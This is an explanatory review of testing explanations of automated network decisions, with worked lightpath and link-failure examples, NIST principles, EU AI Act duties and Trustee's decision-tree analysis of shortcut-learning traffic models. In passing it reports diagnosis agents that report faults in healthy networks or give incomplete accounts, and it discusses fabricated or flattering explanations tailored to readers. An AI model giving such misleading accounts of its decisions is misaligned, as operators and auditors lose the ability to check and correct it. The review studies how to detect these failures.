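# Testing Whether Explanations of Automated Network Decisions Are Faithful and Useful to Operators

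## Automated network decisions and what an explanation of them claims

Software now makes many of the decisions that keep communication networks running. It labels traffic as harmless or hostile, picks routes, and identifies the device that caused an outage. Its decisions often come with an explanation for the engineer on duty, which may be a sentence, a chart or a ranked list of reasons. An explanation can misstate what drove the decision, or it can be accurate but not help the engineer act. Detecting these two failures requires different tests, and an explanation that passes one test may well fail another.

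### Network operations and their vocabulary

An operator is a person who runs a network or is responsible for one. Operators usually work in a network operations centre, a team that watches the whole network and responds when something breaks. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the centre at Alibaba Cloud, whose network connected 87 data centres as of January 2025. In a typical week, the monitoring system there repairs 2,377 anomalies automatically, using predefined rules, and passes 202 harder ones to the engineers. An incident produces 26.4 megabytes of relevant alerts on average, and finding the root cause often takes more than ten minutes. In one case, packet loss began at 01:08. The engineers first suspected a service update, ruled that out at 01:18, settled on one router at 01:26 and had isolated it by 01:30.

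*Some Key Terms for Network Fault and Problem Management* (Davis, Farrel and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common vocabulary for such events within the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Telemetry is the collection of operational data from the network. A fault is an unwanted event at one moment, while a problem is an unwanted state, which can last. A symptom is an observable sign of a problem, and a cause consists of the events that led to the problem. An alert indicates a fault, an alarm signifies a state that needs correcting, and an incident is the resulting disruption of service. In one example, a fibre loses light and then recovers. Customers have their service back, but the problem stays open until someone traces the loss to a bend in the fibre and repairs it. Even then, nobody knows how the fibre became bent.

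An explanation of an automated decision is a claim about the software that made the decision. Checking it is different from checking an explanation of the lost light, which is a claim about the network.

### Three kinds of automated decision

A traffic classifier sorts network traffic into categories such as web browsing, video, voice calls and attacks. Port numbers, which label the type of application, were once enough for this. *Research Challenges in Coupling Artificial Intelligence and Network Management* (François, 2026), a draft from an internet research group, describes how encrypted traffic pushed the field towards learned models. An explanation of a classifier's decision is a claim about which properties of the traffic produced that decision.

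A learned controller repeatedly reads the state of the network and sets a sending rate or a route. During training, it receives a numerical reward for the result. An explanation of its decision covers why it chose one action over the alternatives, and the reason may be the action's effect several steps later.

The third kind is the language-model agent, a language model with tools for querying devices and reading logs, which investigates a fault and writes a diagnosis. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) lists deployments at ByteDance, Meta and Alibaba. The diagnosis explains the fault, and the agent's reasons for reaching it are a second explanation, of the agent's own behaviour. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 agent runs on faults in cloud software and found that agents that located the fault correctly often gave an incomplete account of how it had spread. Agents can also report faults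 that don't exist. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (2026) included 40 healthy networks in its test set, and frontier agents without the paper's formal reasoning tool flagged a fault on almost every one.

Classifiers are in commercial products, but François judges that most AI proposals for network management remain prototypes or have been tested only on simulated networks. Network companies are still expanding their use of automation. Tomás reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (2026) that the company is extending its agents from the radio network to the whole network while keeping human approval for critical changes. An engineer who has to approve a change needs a reason to accept or reject it, and the explanation is often the most readily available one.

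### A rejected lightpath

An optical network carries data as light through fibre, and a lightpath is the route of one signal from end to end. Amplifiers along the way restore the signal but add some noise. The stretch of fibre between two amplifiers is called a span. The modulation format sets how many distinct signal states the transmitter uses. More states carry more data, but they lie closer together, so noise is more likely to make the receiver mistake one for another. The bit error rate is the share of bits that arrive wrong. Link occupancy is how much of a fibre's capacity other signals already use.

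Before deploying a new lightpath, an engineer has to estimate how readable the signal will be at the far end. *An Overview on Application of Machine Learning Techniques in Optical Networks* (2018) notes that accurate analytical models for this are hard to derive, which explains the interest in learned models. The model in *Centralized and Distributed Machine Learning-Based QoT Estimation for Sliceable Optical Networks* (2019) takes seven inputs, including total length, number of amplifiers and modulation format, and its output is used to decide whether the lightpath can meet a required error rate. *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with twelve inputs and raises the problem of a model rejecting a route that looks viable by ordinary engineering rules. The engineer must then decide whether the model has picked up a subtle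 pattern or made a mistake. Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues observe in *Human-Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* (2026) that this engineer is typically not an AI specialist.

In an invented example, a model evaluates a proposed lightpath with 13 spans and a 64-state modulation format. It estimates a bit error rate of 0.006, above the limit of 0.004, and rejects the lightpath. The engineer receives two explanations. The first is only "13 spans, modulation order 64". The second is a paragraph about heavily loaded links, interference from neighbouring signals and the advantages of a less busy route. Most engineers would probably prefer the second, since crowded fibres do cause interference.

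Rerunning the model with link occupancy anywhere from empty to full leaves the estimate at 0.006. Reducing the number of spans from 13 to 6 lowers it to 0.003, and keeping 13 spans but using a 16-state format lowers it to 0.002. Either change turns the rejection into an acceptance, so the first explanation, unlike the second, names what drove this decision.

A model like the one Rezaei and colleagues use has several inputs describing occupancy. If two of them carry the same information, the rerun has to change both, because changing only one may leave the output the same even if the model relies on occupancy. An unchanged output also does not show that occupancy is harmless in the fibre, since the model may be wrong to ignore it. An engineer would want to know about such an error, which the second explanation conceals.

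A milder version of the error occurred in the study by Rezaei and colleagues. For one lightpath, the number of spans and the modulation format dominated the estimate, and link occupancy contributed almost nothing. A language model asked for a short explanation named the right two inputs but misread a minus sign and wrote that more spans reduce errors. The span count had lowered the estimate because this lightpath had only six spans, so the sensible advice was to keep the number of spans low.

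### Faithful, plausible, comprehensible, useful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the distinction that most later work relies on. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. They worried that researchers measured plausibility and reported it as faithfulness. They considered a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggested that this may be the worst case, because the judge then acts on reasons the model never used.

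Two further properties describe an explanation's effect on its reader. Comprehension is what the reader can correctly predict or judge about the system afterwards. Usefulness is an improvement in the reader's decisions or speed. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that papers in this field use one word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity. It therefore helps to look at cases where each property occurs without the other three.

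A printout of every numerical comparison the model made on the rejected lightpath would be perfectly faithful, but it would run to many pages, convince nobody, and help nobody predict or decide anything. Subhash and colleagues note that capturing a model's decision process accurately often conflicts with keeping the effort of reading low. The paragraph about occupancy is only plausible. An engineer who believes it will expect a quieter route to pass and will waste time finding one. An explanation can also provide comprehension alone. Suppose the network company numbers its long-distance routes from 700 upwards and the explanation reads "routes in the 700s fail". The model never receives the route number, no engineer would accept it as a reason, and it doesn't help get the lightpath accepted, yet anyone who knows the rule can predict most verdicts. Finally, an explanation can be useful by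 accident. An engineer may see at once that the stated reason is wrong, notice the link to the amplifier readings beside it, and finish sooner than without the explanation.

A faithful explanation of a bad model should look implausible, and it can still be useful. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, turned published traffic models into readable decision trees and found shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. A security engineer would find such a rule absurd as a reason for flagging traffic, but it correctly describes the model, and knowing it might stop a bad deployment.

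Usefulness is the property most easily mistaken for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a fictional system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Better performance by users is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

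A favourable rating is even weaker evidence. Operators at Alibaba Cloud scored the explanations from the company's diagnosis agent from 0 to 2 and seldom gave a 0. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the helpful context that the explanations contained even when the top-ranked device was wrong. The same study found that the agent cut the time to identify a root cause by 20.5% on average, which measures the usefulness of the ranking and the explanation together.

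### Post-hoc does not mean fabricated

A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate step produces after the decision. A fabricated rationale is a post-hoc explanation whose reasons played no part in the decision. A post-hoc explanation can still be true, although people often confuse the two terms. The rerun of the lightpath model was post-hoc, and it identified the inputs that mattered. Inputs that mattered can also be identified by a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers computed after the decision to score how much each input contributed to one output. The paragraph about occupancy was both post-hoc and fabricated.

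An explanation can be fabricated without any intent to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to write what a person would have written, and nothing in its training ties the text to the model's computation. The text will be right by luck if the model relies on what people rely on.

Explanations that are not post-hoc also need testing. Some designers build models to be readable from the start, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must still be verified. Their example is attention, the weights a language model gives to different parts of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. The same caution applies to a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before its answer, because coming first does not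 prove that the trace produced the answer.

### Why fidelity depends on a chosen test

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Testers therefore compute a fidelity score, which measures how closely the explanation matches the model under a stated procedure. The choice of procedure can determine the result.

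Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace this to the explanation itself. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. "Rejected because of 13 spans" could mean that the rejection depends on the span count, so that changing it would change the verdict. It could also mean that 13 spans are enough for a rejection, whatever the other inputs. Each reading has a standard test. Let s(x) measure the model's support for its decision on input x, and let R be the set of inputs that the explanation names. Then

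comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R reset)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with everything except R reset)

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the inputs it names should sharply reduce support for the decision, and a low sufficiency score, because those inputs should be enough to support the decision on their own.

For the lightpath, let s be 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance, and let "reset" mean replacing a value with that of an ordinary accepted lightpath, which has 6 spans and 16 states. Suppose an explanation names only the spans. Resetting them produces an acceptance, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible score. Keeping the 13 spans and resetting everything else also produces an acceptance, so sufficiency is 1, the worst possible score. The explanation therefore passes the comprehensiveness test but fails the sufficiency test. An explanation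 that names both spans and modulation passes both tests, and one that names only occupancy fails both.

Shanklin and colleagues show that two such criteria can even rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they compare eight criteria that differ in which inputs the tester changes and what counts as a good response. The result can also depend on the replacement values. The first test above might have come out differently with 12 spans as the "ordinary" value. Shanklin and colleagues advise choosing the test according to how the explanation will be used. An engineer trying to rescue the lightpath needs to know what to change, which favours comprehensiveness, while a colleague who wants a rule for spotting hopeless requests needs to know what is enough to make a request hopeless, which favours sufficiency. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their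 Social Attribution*, describe highlights that are faithful but still fail because people take them to mean something else.

The two readings make "is this explanation faithful?" an incomplete question, but they don't make faithfulness arbitrary, since the occupancy paragraph is unfaithful on either one. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against yes-or-no answers to this question, because an explanation simplifies and so will depart from the model somewhere. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

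Fidelity tests cover only part of the ground. The main kinds of test for network explanations, and the question each one answers, are these:

| Kind of test | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the model | Changes inputs or builds a simpler copy, then compares the results with the explanation | Does the explanation match the model's behaviour, on a stated reading? |
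| Expert rating | Asks specialists to score the text | Do informed readers judge it correct and helpful? |
| Intervention on an agent's evidence | Removes or alters a log or measurement and runs the agent again | Did the diagnosis depend on the evidence the agent cited? |
| Experiment with operators | Compares operators' work with and without the explanation | Do they predict the system better, and decide better or faster? |
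| Decision record | Logs inputs, model version, tool calls, checks and action at the time | What did the system have in front of it, and what did it do? |

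## Who reads the explanations and what each reader must decide

The right explanation of a rejected lightpath depends on how the engineer plans to use it. Managers, planners and auditors also read explanations of network decisions, and each must make a different decision. A test of usefulness must therefore start with a particular reader and the decision that reader must make.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general framework for this. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should satisfy four principles:

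- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output.
- **Meaningful:** the intended readers understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

Explanation accuracy is close to faithfulness, and "meaningful" is close to comprehension. None of the four principles requires the reader to decide better or faster, so a system could satisfy them all without being useful. Phillips and colleagues add that what people find meaningful depends on their role and prior knowledge, and changes as they gain experience. They consider adapting measurement to different audiences an unsolved problem.

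### Five readers

Phillips and colleagues distinguish broad groups such as developers, end users and policy makers, but network operations needs a finer division. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Network Operations* (Rokui, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats troubleshooting and planning as separate uses of AI. The engineer who troubleshoots has far less time than the planner. Companies such as Deutsche Telekom also have a person approve critical changes. Other readers include whoever maintains the model and the auditor or regulator who may later ask whether the company was in control of it.

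| Reader | Decision | Time available | Main question | Sign that the explanation worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on shift | Act on the output now, or investigate first | Minutes | Why this link, and may I override? | Accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones, without taking longer |
| Network planner | Change a route, add capacity, or leave the design alone | Days to months | Why not the alternative? | Picks a change that has the expected effect when the model runs again |
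| Person approving a change | Approve, refuse, or ask for a smaller change | Minutes to hours | What if I approve, and what if I refuse? | Correctly states what the change will affect and how to undo it |
| Model's maintainer | Keep, retrain or withdraw the model | Hours to weeks | Why this output, and what if an input changes? | Predicts outputs for new inputs and finds a fault that a tester planted |
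| Auditor or regulator | Judge whether the company had adequate control | Weeks to months | Why did the system and the staff act as they did, and who could override? | Reaches the same account as a second auditor working alone from the same records |

The times are approximate, and in a small company one person may fill several of these roles. The last column lists reader actions that an observer could see, not ratings. Measuring them properly takes experiments with operators.

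The planner's question may be the hardest to answer well. Phillips and colleagues note that people can find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it did not do something else.

### One incident, five explanations

In an invented example, a model estimates the probability that each fibre link will fail within the next hour. When the estimate exceeds 0.80, the system proposes moving the link's traffic to a backup path, and the duty manager has to approve the move. At 02:14 the estimate for link K reaches 0.91. Over the previous twenty minutes, the receiver has corrected ten times as many bit errors as usual, and the light reaching it has fallen to half its normal level. Rerunning the model with one input changed at a time gives these estimates:

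| Input changed | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| Corrected errors back to normal | 0.35 |
| Light level back to normal | 0.62 |
| Traffic load set anywhere from 10% to 90% | 0.90 to 0.92 |

A normal value for either the errors or the light level would have cancelled the proposal, while the traffic load hardly mattered. The model also has no input for maintenance work, so it can't distinguish a failing fibre from one that a technician is handling. All five explanations share these core facts.

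The engineer on shift needs two sentences: "Link K may fail within the hour, because corrected errors have risen tenfold and the light level has halved. The model has no maintenance data, so check the schedule before acting." The schedule lists a technician at a cabinet on that fibre. The engineer phones the technician, who reseats a loose connector, and both readings return to normal by 02:25.

Meanwhile the duty manager has to decide whether to approve the move, which would fill the backup path to 85% of its capacity. Refusing it risks an outage if the estimate is right. The explanation should label the 85% figure as the result of a separate capacity calculation, because rerunning the failure model can't confirm it. The manager's version also mentions the missing maintenance data, which is a good reason to wait for the technician's answer. The explanation worked even though the manager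 then refused the move the system proposed.

A week later, a planner considering a new route to take some traffic off link K asks why the model did not flag link L, which is busier. The answer is that link L's errors and light level were normal, and that load barely affects the estimate. A new route might be worth building for other reasons, but it would not have prevented this alert.

The model's maintainer gets the full set of reruns and the model version, and can see that a maintenance schedule would be a valuable input. Months later, an auditor reads the time, the model version, the inputs, the estimate and its limit, and the manager's reason for refusing. The auditor also needs to know that the model had no maintenance data, because this shows why human approval mattered.

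### The risk in tailoring

Writing five versions of an explanation can tempt the writer to tell each reader what they want to hear. The engineer may want reassurance that moving the traffic is safe, and the manager may hope the change is routine. The auditor can write a shorter report if every step seems to have followed procedure. The company that sells or runs the system usually benefits if they believe these things.

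An explanation can meet the first two principles of Phillips and colleagues and still be false, so they add an accuracy principle that "imposes veracity". They allow the level of detail to vary with the audience. For example, a neuroscience professor can describe a new finding differently to a colleague and to an undergraduate without contradicting it.

An explanation can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the engineer's version had omitted the point about maintenance. Its reasons would still have been faithful, but the engineer would probably have pressed for an unnecessary move. An explanation should therefore omit a fact only if including it would not change the reader's decision. Testers can check this by giving some engineers the short version and others the full core, and comparing their decisions.

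Rewording can also introduce errors, as the misread minus sign in the lightpath study by Rezaei and colleagues showed. A fidelity test on the core doesn't catch these errors, so someone has to check each of the five texts against the core. Linking all five texts to one record also lets readers compare versions, which makes it harder to give engineers one reason and a regulator another.

The signs in the table also offer some protection against flattering explanations, provided that testers include cases where the system is wrong. A flattering explanation makes readers more willing to accept every output, so it will seem to work until they should reject one. The risk of flattery is therefore mainly a reason not to judge explanations by reader satisfaction. It remains more serious for auditors, because the company decides what to record before any auditor arrives.

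### What network staff ask for

The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 250 North American IT decision-makers with direct experience of AI for network management for its report *AI-Driven Networks*. EMA (2023) announced the results on 4 May 2023 and named Broadcom and Juniper Networks, which both sell networking products, as sponsors. Only 36% of respondents considered their organisation completely successful with the technology. McGillicuddy adds in *New EMA Research Discovers High Hopes and Hard Lessons with AI-Driven NetOps* that 40% thought their organisation fully effective at evaluating AI network management products, and that respondents expected explanation features to help with evaluation.

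In a newer survey, EMA questioned 458 IT professionals in North America and Europe in November 2025. McGillicuddy's *AI-Driven NetOps* (2026), an EMA page announcing a webinar on the results, names Broadcom and Infoblox as research sponsors. Complete success was claimed by 35% of respondents, almost the same share as in 2023, although the two samples cover different regions.

The newer results on trust are harder to interpret. About 47% of respondents said their AI tools gave false or mistaken insights somewhat or very often, yet 96% trusted the tools at least somewhat, though only 31% trusted them completely. This could be appropriate reliance if staff catch the errors and use the rest. McGillicuddy suggests something similar, because organisations reporting complete success were nearly as likely to see frequent errors as infrequent ones. The survey did not test whether anyone caught the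 errors.

EMA also asked how vendors could best earn trust in their AI features:

| What vendors could provide | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Openness about lessons learned and mistakes | 56% |
| The systems and logs behind each insight | 50% |
| Charts or decision trees showing how the tool found it | 47% |
| Access to the data, to confirm the insight by hand | 45% |
| Confidence scores | 43% |
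| Explanations in ordinary language | 41% |
| A way to mark insights as right or wrong | 38% |

Sources and access to data rank above explanations in ordinary language, which suggests that many respondents want to be able to check an answer. However, the gaps are modest, and stated preferences don't show that explanations are faithful or useful. Limited ability to audit or verify the AI's results was a technical obstacle for 27% of respondents.

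Engineers and architects noticed errors more often than middle managers and executives did, so a manager who approves changes may overestimate the system's reliability. Explanations for managers should probably include the system's record of mistakes. Almost half of respondents wanted AI to act extensively on the network without human involvement, and another 50% would allow this only for low-risk operations. One network tools architect told EMA, "I'm not ready for AI to go loose and fix the problem."

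The survey is weaker evidence about the engineer on shift, because managers and executives made up more than half of the sample and administrators, engineers and architects only about a third. EMA's breakdown of job titles does not list network operations centre staff separately.

### The Research Task Force draft

The Internet Research Task Force, which studies longer-term questions alongside the internet's standards body, has a research group on network management. The July 2026 draft by François and others on coupling AI with network management records the group's consensus but is not a standard. Section 7 discusses whether operators will accept AI.

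In Section 7.1 of the draft, on explainability, François observes that people cannot read what a trained model has learned, which makes the model hard to debug and its performance hard to guarantee firmly. Users of a film recommender put up with this, but network engineers are used to algorithms with clear guarantees and established ways of troubleshooting, so François calls better debugging and guarantees for AI "a must". François also suggests working backwards through a digital twin, a software replica of the network, to explain a model's output. Most of this concerns the model's maintainer, though the draft does not identify maintainers or any other readers as a separate audience.

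Section 7.3 is about keeping humans in the loop. For a classifier, François describes a system that uses high-confidence predictions directly and passes low-confidence ones to an expert, whose decisions then become training data. For learned controllers, the options include training on recorded decisions by human experts and basing the reward on human feedback.

The confidence rule determines when a person gets involved, but it doesn't explain the system's decision to that person. It can also leave people out when they are needed. If the company in the example had treated 0.91 as high confidence, the system would have moved link K's traffic without a person's approval, and nobody would have checked the maintenance schedule.

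Neither section sets a fidelity test, but the draft recommends safeguards that don't rely on explanations, such as rejecting an output that assigns more bandwidth to a flow than the link can carry. Rokui and colleagues describe a separate effort, ICON, that may fill part of the gap. It is exploring how people could monitor network agents, record their behaviour and intervene when they misbehave.

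### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has duties about explanations, and the main ones apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A network company that buys a failure-prediction tool is the deployer.

RGPD's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions that are correct, complete and comprehensible to them. The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the people who oversee the system while it runs. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

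These duties match several questions in the audience table, including whether the reader may override the decision. The duties do not include testing whether explanations are faithful, so an unfaithful explanation could still mislead an overseer.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the new starting dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I.

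Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set two conditions:

- The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could injure people or damage property.
- The organisation using it must be one that a member state has formally identified as critical, under a separate directive on resilience.

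The services covered include public communications networks, internet exchange points, cloud services and data centres, but the first condition excludes most network software. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classify a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not trouble-ticket management, network optimisation or load prediction. The draft guidelines also exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity.

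On this reading, neither a classifier that only detects attacks nor a model that estimates lightpath quality is high-risk under this heading. A diagnosis agent that only advises engineers probably isn't either. The boundary is less clear for anomaly detection software. In electricity grids, the European Commission counts anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown, but not when it only warns the control room as one precaution among several. A network system that shuts down overheating equipment could well be high-risk. AI built into a regulated product such as radio equipment may also be high-risk through Annex I.

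The Commission issued the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI* (2026) describes them as non-binding but likely to become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In the meantime, a network company can follow Articles 13 and 14 voluntarily. The Commission expects some buyers to ask for compliant systems whether or not they have been identified as critical.

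Customers are a possible sixth audience, but the Act does little for them. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly harms them. It excludes systems listed under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure, and does not apply to network software that is not high-risk. A customer who loses service because of an automated routing decision would therefore normally have to rely on another law for a right to an explanation.

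## Checking a readable copy of the model: decision trees

Reading explanations of single decisions is a slow way for a model's maintainer to learn how the model behaves in general. The maintainer can instead train and read a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original. The usual choice is a decision tree. It puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the destination port at most 21?", until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. An engineer can read each path from top to bottom as a rule.

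The tree is a separate model, so its rules may differ from those of the original model. The standard check is to run both on the same inputs and measure how well their outputs match.

### How Trustee extracts a tree

Trustee is the tool that Jacobs and colleagues built for their study of traffic models. It only needs to be able to run the model and see the outputs, so it works with any kind of classifier or numerical predictor. The user supplies the model and a dataset, usually the one that trained it. Trustee then goes through these steps:

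1. It runs the model on every input and records the outputs. These replace the true labels, because the tree has to copy the model's mistakes too.
2. It draws a random sample, by default 30% of the data, trains a tree on part of the sample and tests it on the rest.
3. It finds the test inputs on which the tree and the model disagree, and adds them to the data again with the model's outputs. Later trees therefore get more practice on the difficult inputs.
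4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, by default 50 times, and keeps the tree that matches the model best.
5. It prunes that tree to the k branches that handle the most inputs. The suggested starting value of k is 10.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, by default ten times, and returns the pruned tree that agrees most, on average, with the other nine.

With these settings, Trustee trains 500 trees to produce one explanation. The last step guards against an unlucky sample. Jacobs and colleagues switched it off and ran Trustee 50 times on one attack classifier. Most of the trees agreed closely, but a few had a mean agreement of only about 80%. An engineer who ran Trustee once without the last step could have received one of those.

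### Fidelity, complexity and stability

For a classifier, Trustee measures fidelity with the F1 score, treating the model's outputs as the correct answers. Suppose the model looks for attacks among flows, where a flow is one exchange of packets between two machines. Precision is the share of the tree's flagged flows that the model also flagged. Recall is the share of the model's flagged flows that the tree also flagged. Then

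F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Simple agreement can be misleading when attacks are rare. If the model flags 50 of 1,000 flows, a tree that never flags anything agrees with it on 950 of them, or 95%, but its recall and F1 for attacks are both zero. A second tree flags 50 flows, 40 of which the model also flagged. It agrees with the model on 98% of flows, only three points more than the first tree, but its F1 for attacks is 0.8.

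Averaging F1 over the two classes can hide the problem again. The tree that never flags anything has an F1 of 0.97 for harmless flows. Its plain average is 0.49, but its average weighted by class size is 0.93. A single fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how the tester averaged it.

Some models output a number instead of a class. For these, Trustee uses R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(mᵢ − tᵢ)² / Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²

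Here mᵢ is the model's output on input i, tᵢ is the tree's output, and m̄ is the model's average output. A perfect copy scores 1, and a tree that always gives the model's average scores 0.

The sample code in Trustee's documentation prints one report on the tree's fidelity, which compares the tree with the model, and another on its accuracy, which compares the tree with the true labels. A tree that perfectly copies an inaccurate model will have high fidelity but low accuracy.

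Complexity is the size of the tree, counted in nodes or branches. Jacobs and colleagues also want rules that a specialist can recognise, which a small tree doesn't guarantee. A test on "byte 49", for example, is short but obscure. Later tools such as Agua explain decisions using networking concepts instead.

Stability is how often trees from repeated runs give the same output for the same input. It does not compare the rules inside the trees, so two trees can give the same output for every flow while testing different properties of the flows.

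### Shortcuts in published traffic models

*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes how shortcuts arise in encrypted traffic. The model can't read the contents, so it relies on packet headers and timing, and some of these features match the labels only because of how the data was recorded. A timestamp field may identify a mobile app perfectly in one dataset but be useless once phones randomise or disable it.

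Trustee helps an expert look for shortcuts by adding a trust report to the tree. The report gives the number of inputs that follow each branch and the spread of values for the main features. It also shows what happens when the user removes the top features and retrains the model. The user needs knowledge of networks to interpret the report. A tree that needs only two or three features often indicates a shortcut, but the task may simply be easy.

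The clearest case is a neural network that detects whether traffic has passed through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel. It reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee produced a tree with only three tests and a fidelity of 1.00. The tests used bytes 43, 47 and 49, which belong to the packet headers and do not indicate whether a VPN was used.

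Jacobs and colleagues found the cause in the recordings. All the non-VPN sessions began with an Ethernet header, which carries hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN sessions lacked one. Byte 49 was therefore a protocol number, 6 or 17, in most VPN samples and part of a hardware address in the others. The test "byte 49 ≤ 17" separated the two classes almost perfectly.

To confirm the shortcut, they overwrote parts of the test data and ran the model again:

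| Bytes altered | Model's F1 against the true labels |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The second row contradicts the tree. If the model had used those three tests, it would have misclassified every altered VPN sample, but its score did not change. In a 2023 talk, Jacobs and colleagues pointed to byte 23, which records the capture file's link type and also differs between the classes. They had found a real flaw in the data by using the tree, even though it did not correctly show which bytes the model depended on.

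A second case involved a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many trees. It was meant to recognise 13 attacks, including Heartbleed, which makes a flawed server send back the contents of its memory. The extracted tree had 899 nodes. Pruned to three branches, it separated every Heartbleed sample by the size of the server's largest packet. After Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attacker in the recordings had never closed the connection. They generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that did close it, and the model missed all of them.

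The third model, nPrintML, receives 4,480 features, most of them single bits from packet headers, and had an F1 of 0.999 at detecting attacks. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that each router lowers by one. Windows and Linux start the counter at different values, and in this dataset the attacks came from outside the network while the harmless traffic came from inside. The field therefore indicated which machine had sent the traffic. Jacobs and colleagues removed this and other prominent fields, retraining the model until only the TCP options were left, and the F1 was still 0.990. On traffic from their own campus, the original model's average F1 was 0.282, and it detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows.

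Kitsune, the fourth model, gives traffic an anomaly score. A tree with three branches reproduced its scores on a recorded attack with an R-squared of 0.94, mainly by using the number of packets per unit of time. The recorded attack had an unusually high packet rate, about six times that of the harmless traffic. When the researchers spread the attack packets out over time, the scores fell to the level of harmless traffic. They concluded only that Kitsune was unreliable for this attack.

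By January 2025 the group had examined nine models from eight papers. Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* that none was credible, meaning both understood and able to work in new settings. They traced every failure to the training data. The papers came from an informal survey and had to be reproducible, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is. All nine models also had F1 scores close to 1, and one would expect to find shortcuts in such models.

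### How far altered inputs can confirm a shortcut

Accuracy can drop after tampering because the model relied on the altered field, or because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Shortcut in Generalization*. They set the network addresses to zero in the test data for two recent traffic models, YaTC and NetMamba, and F1 fell by 11 to 13 points. When they trained the models on data with the same zeros, nearly all of the drop disappeared. For a third model, ET-BERT, a gap of 47.1 points remained on one dataset.

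Yu and colleagues conclude that a drop in performance after tampering with a field doesn't by itself show that the model relies on that field. However, retraining produces a new model, which may have learned to use something else. Its recovery shows that the task is possible without addresses, but the original model may still have relied on them. The same applies to nPrintML, where retraining showed how many other shortcuts the data contained.

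This weakens the evidence in the last rows of the VPN table, since overwriting 128 bytes may produce sessions unlike any real ones. The Heartbleed result is stronger because the new attacks were real traffic. Jacobs and colleagues recommend altering inputs only when new data is hard to get, and keeping the altered inputs realistic.

### Metis: trees for learned controllers

Two years before Trustee, a team led from Tsinghua University applied a similar method to controllers, whose decisions affect the conditions they face next. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presented Metis, which extracts trees from controllers that act on local information and uses a separate method for systems that plan across a whole network.

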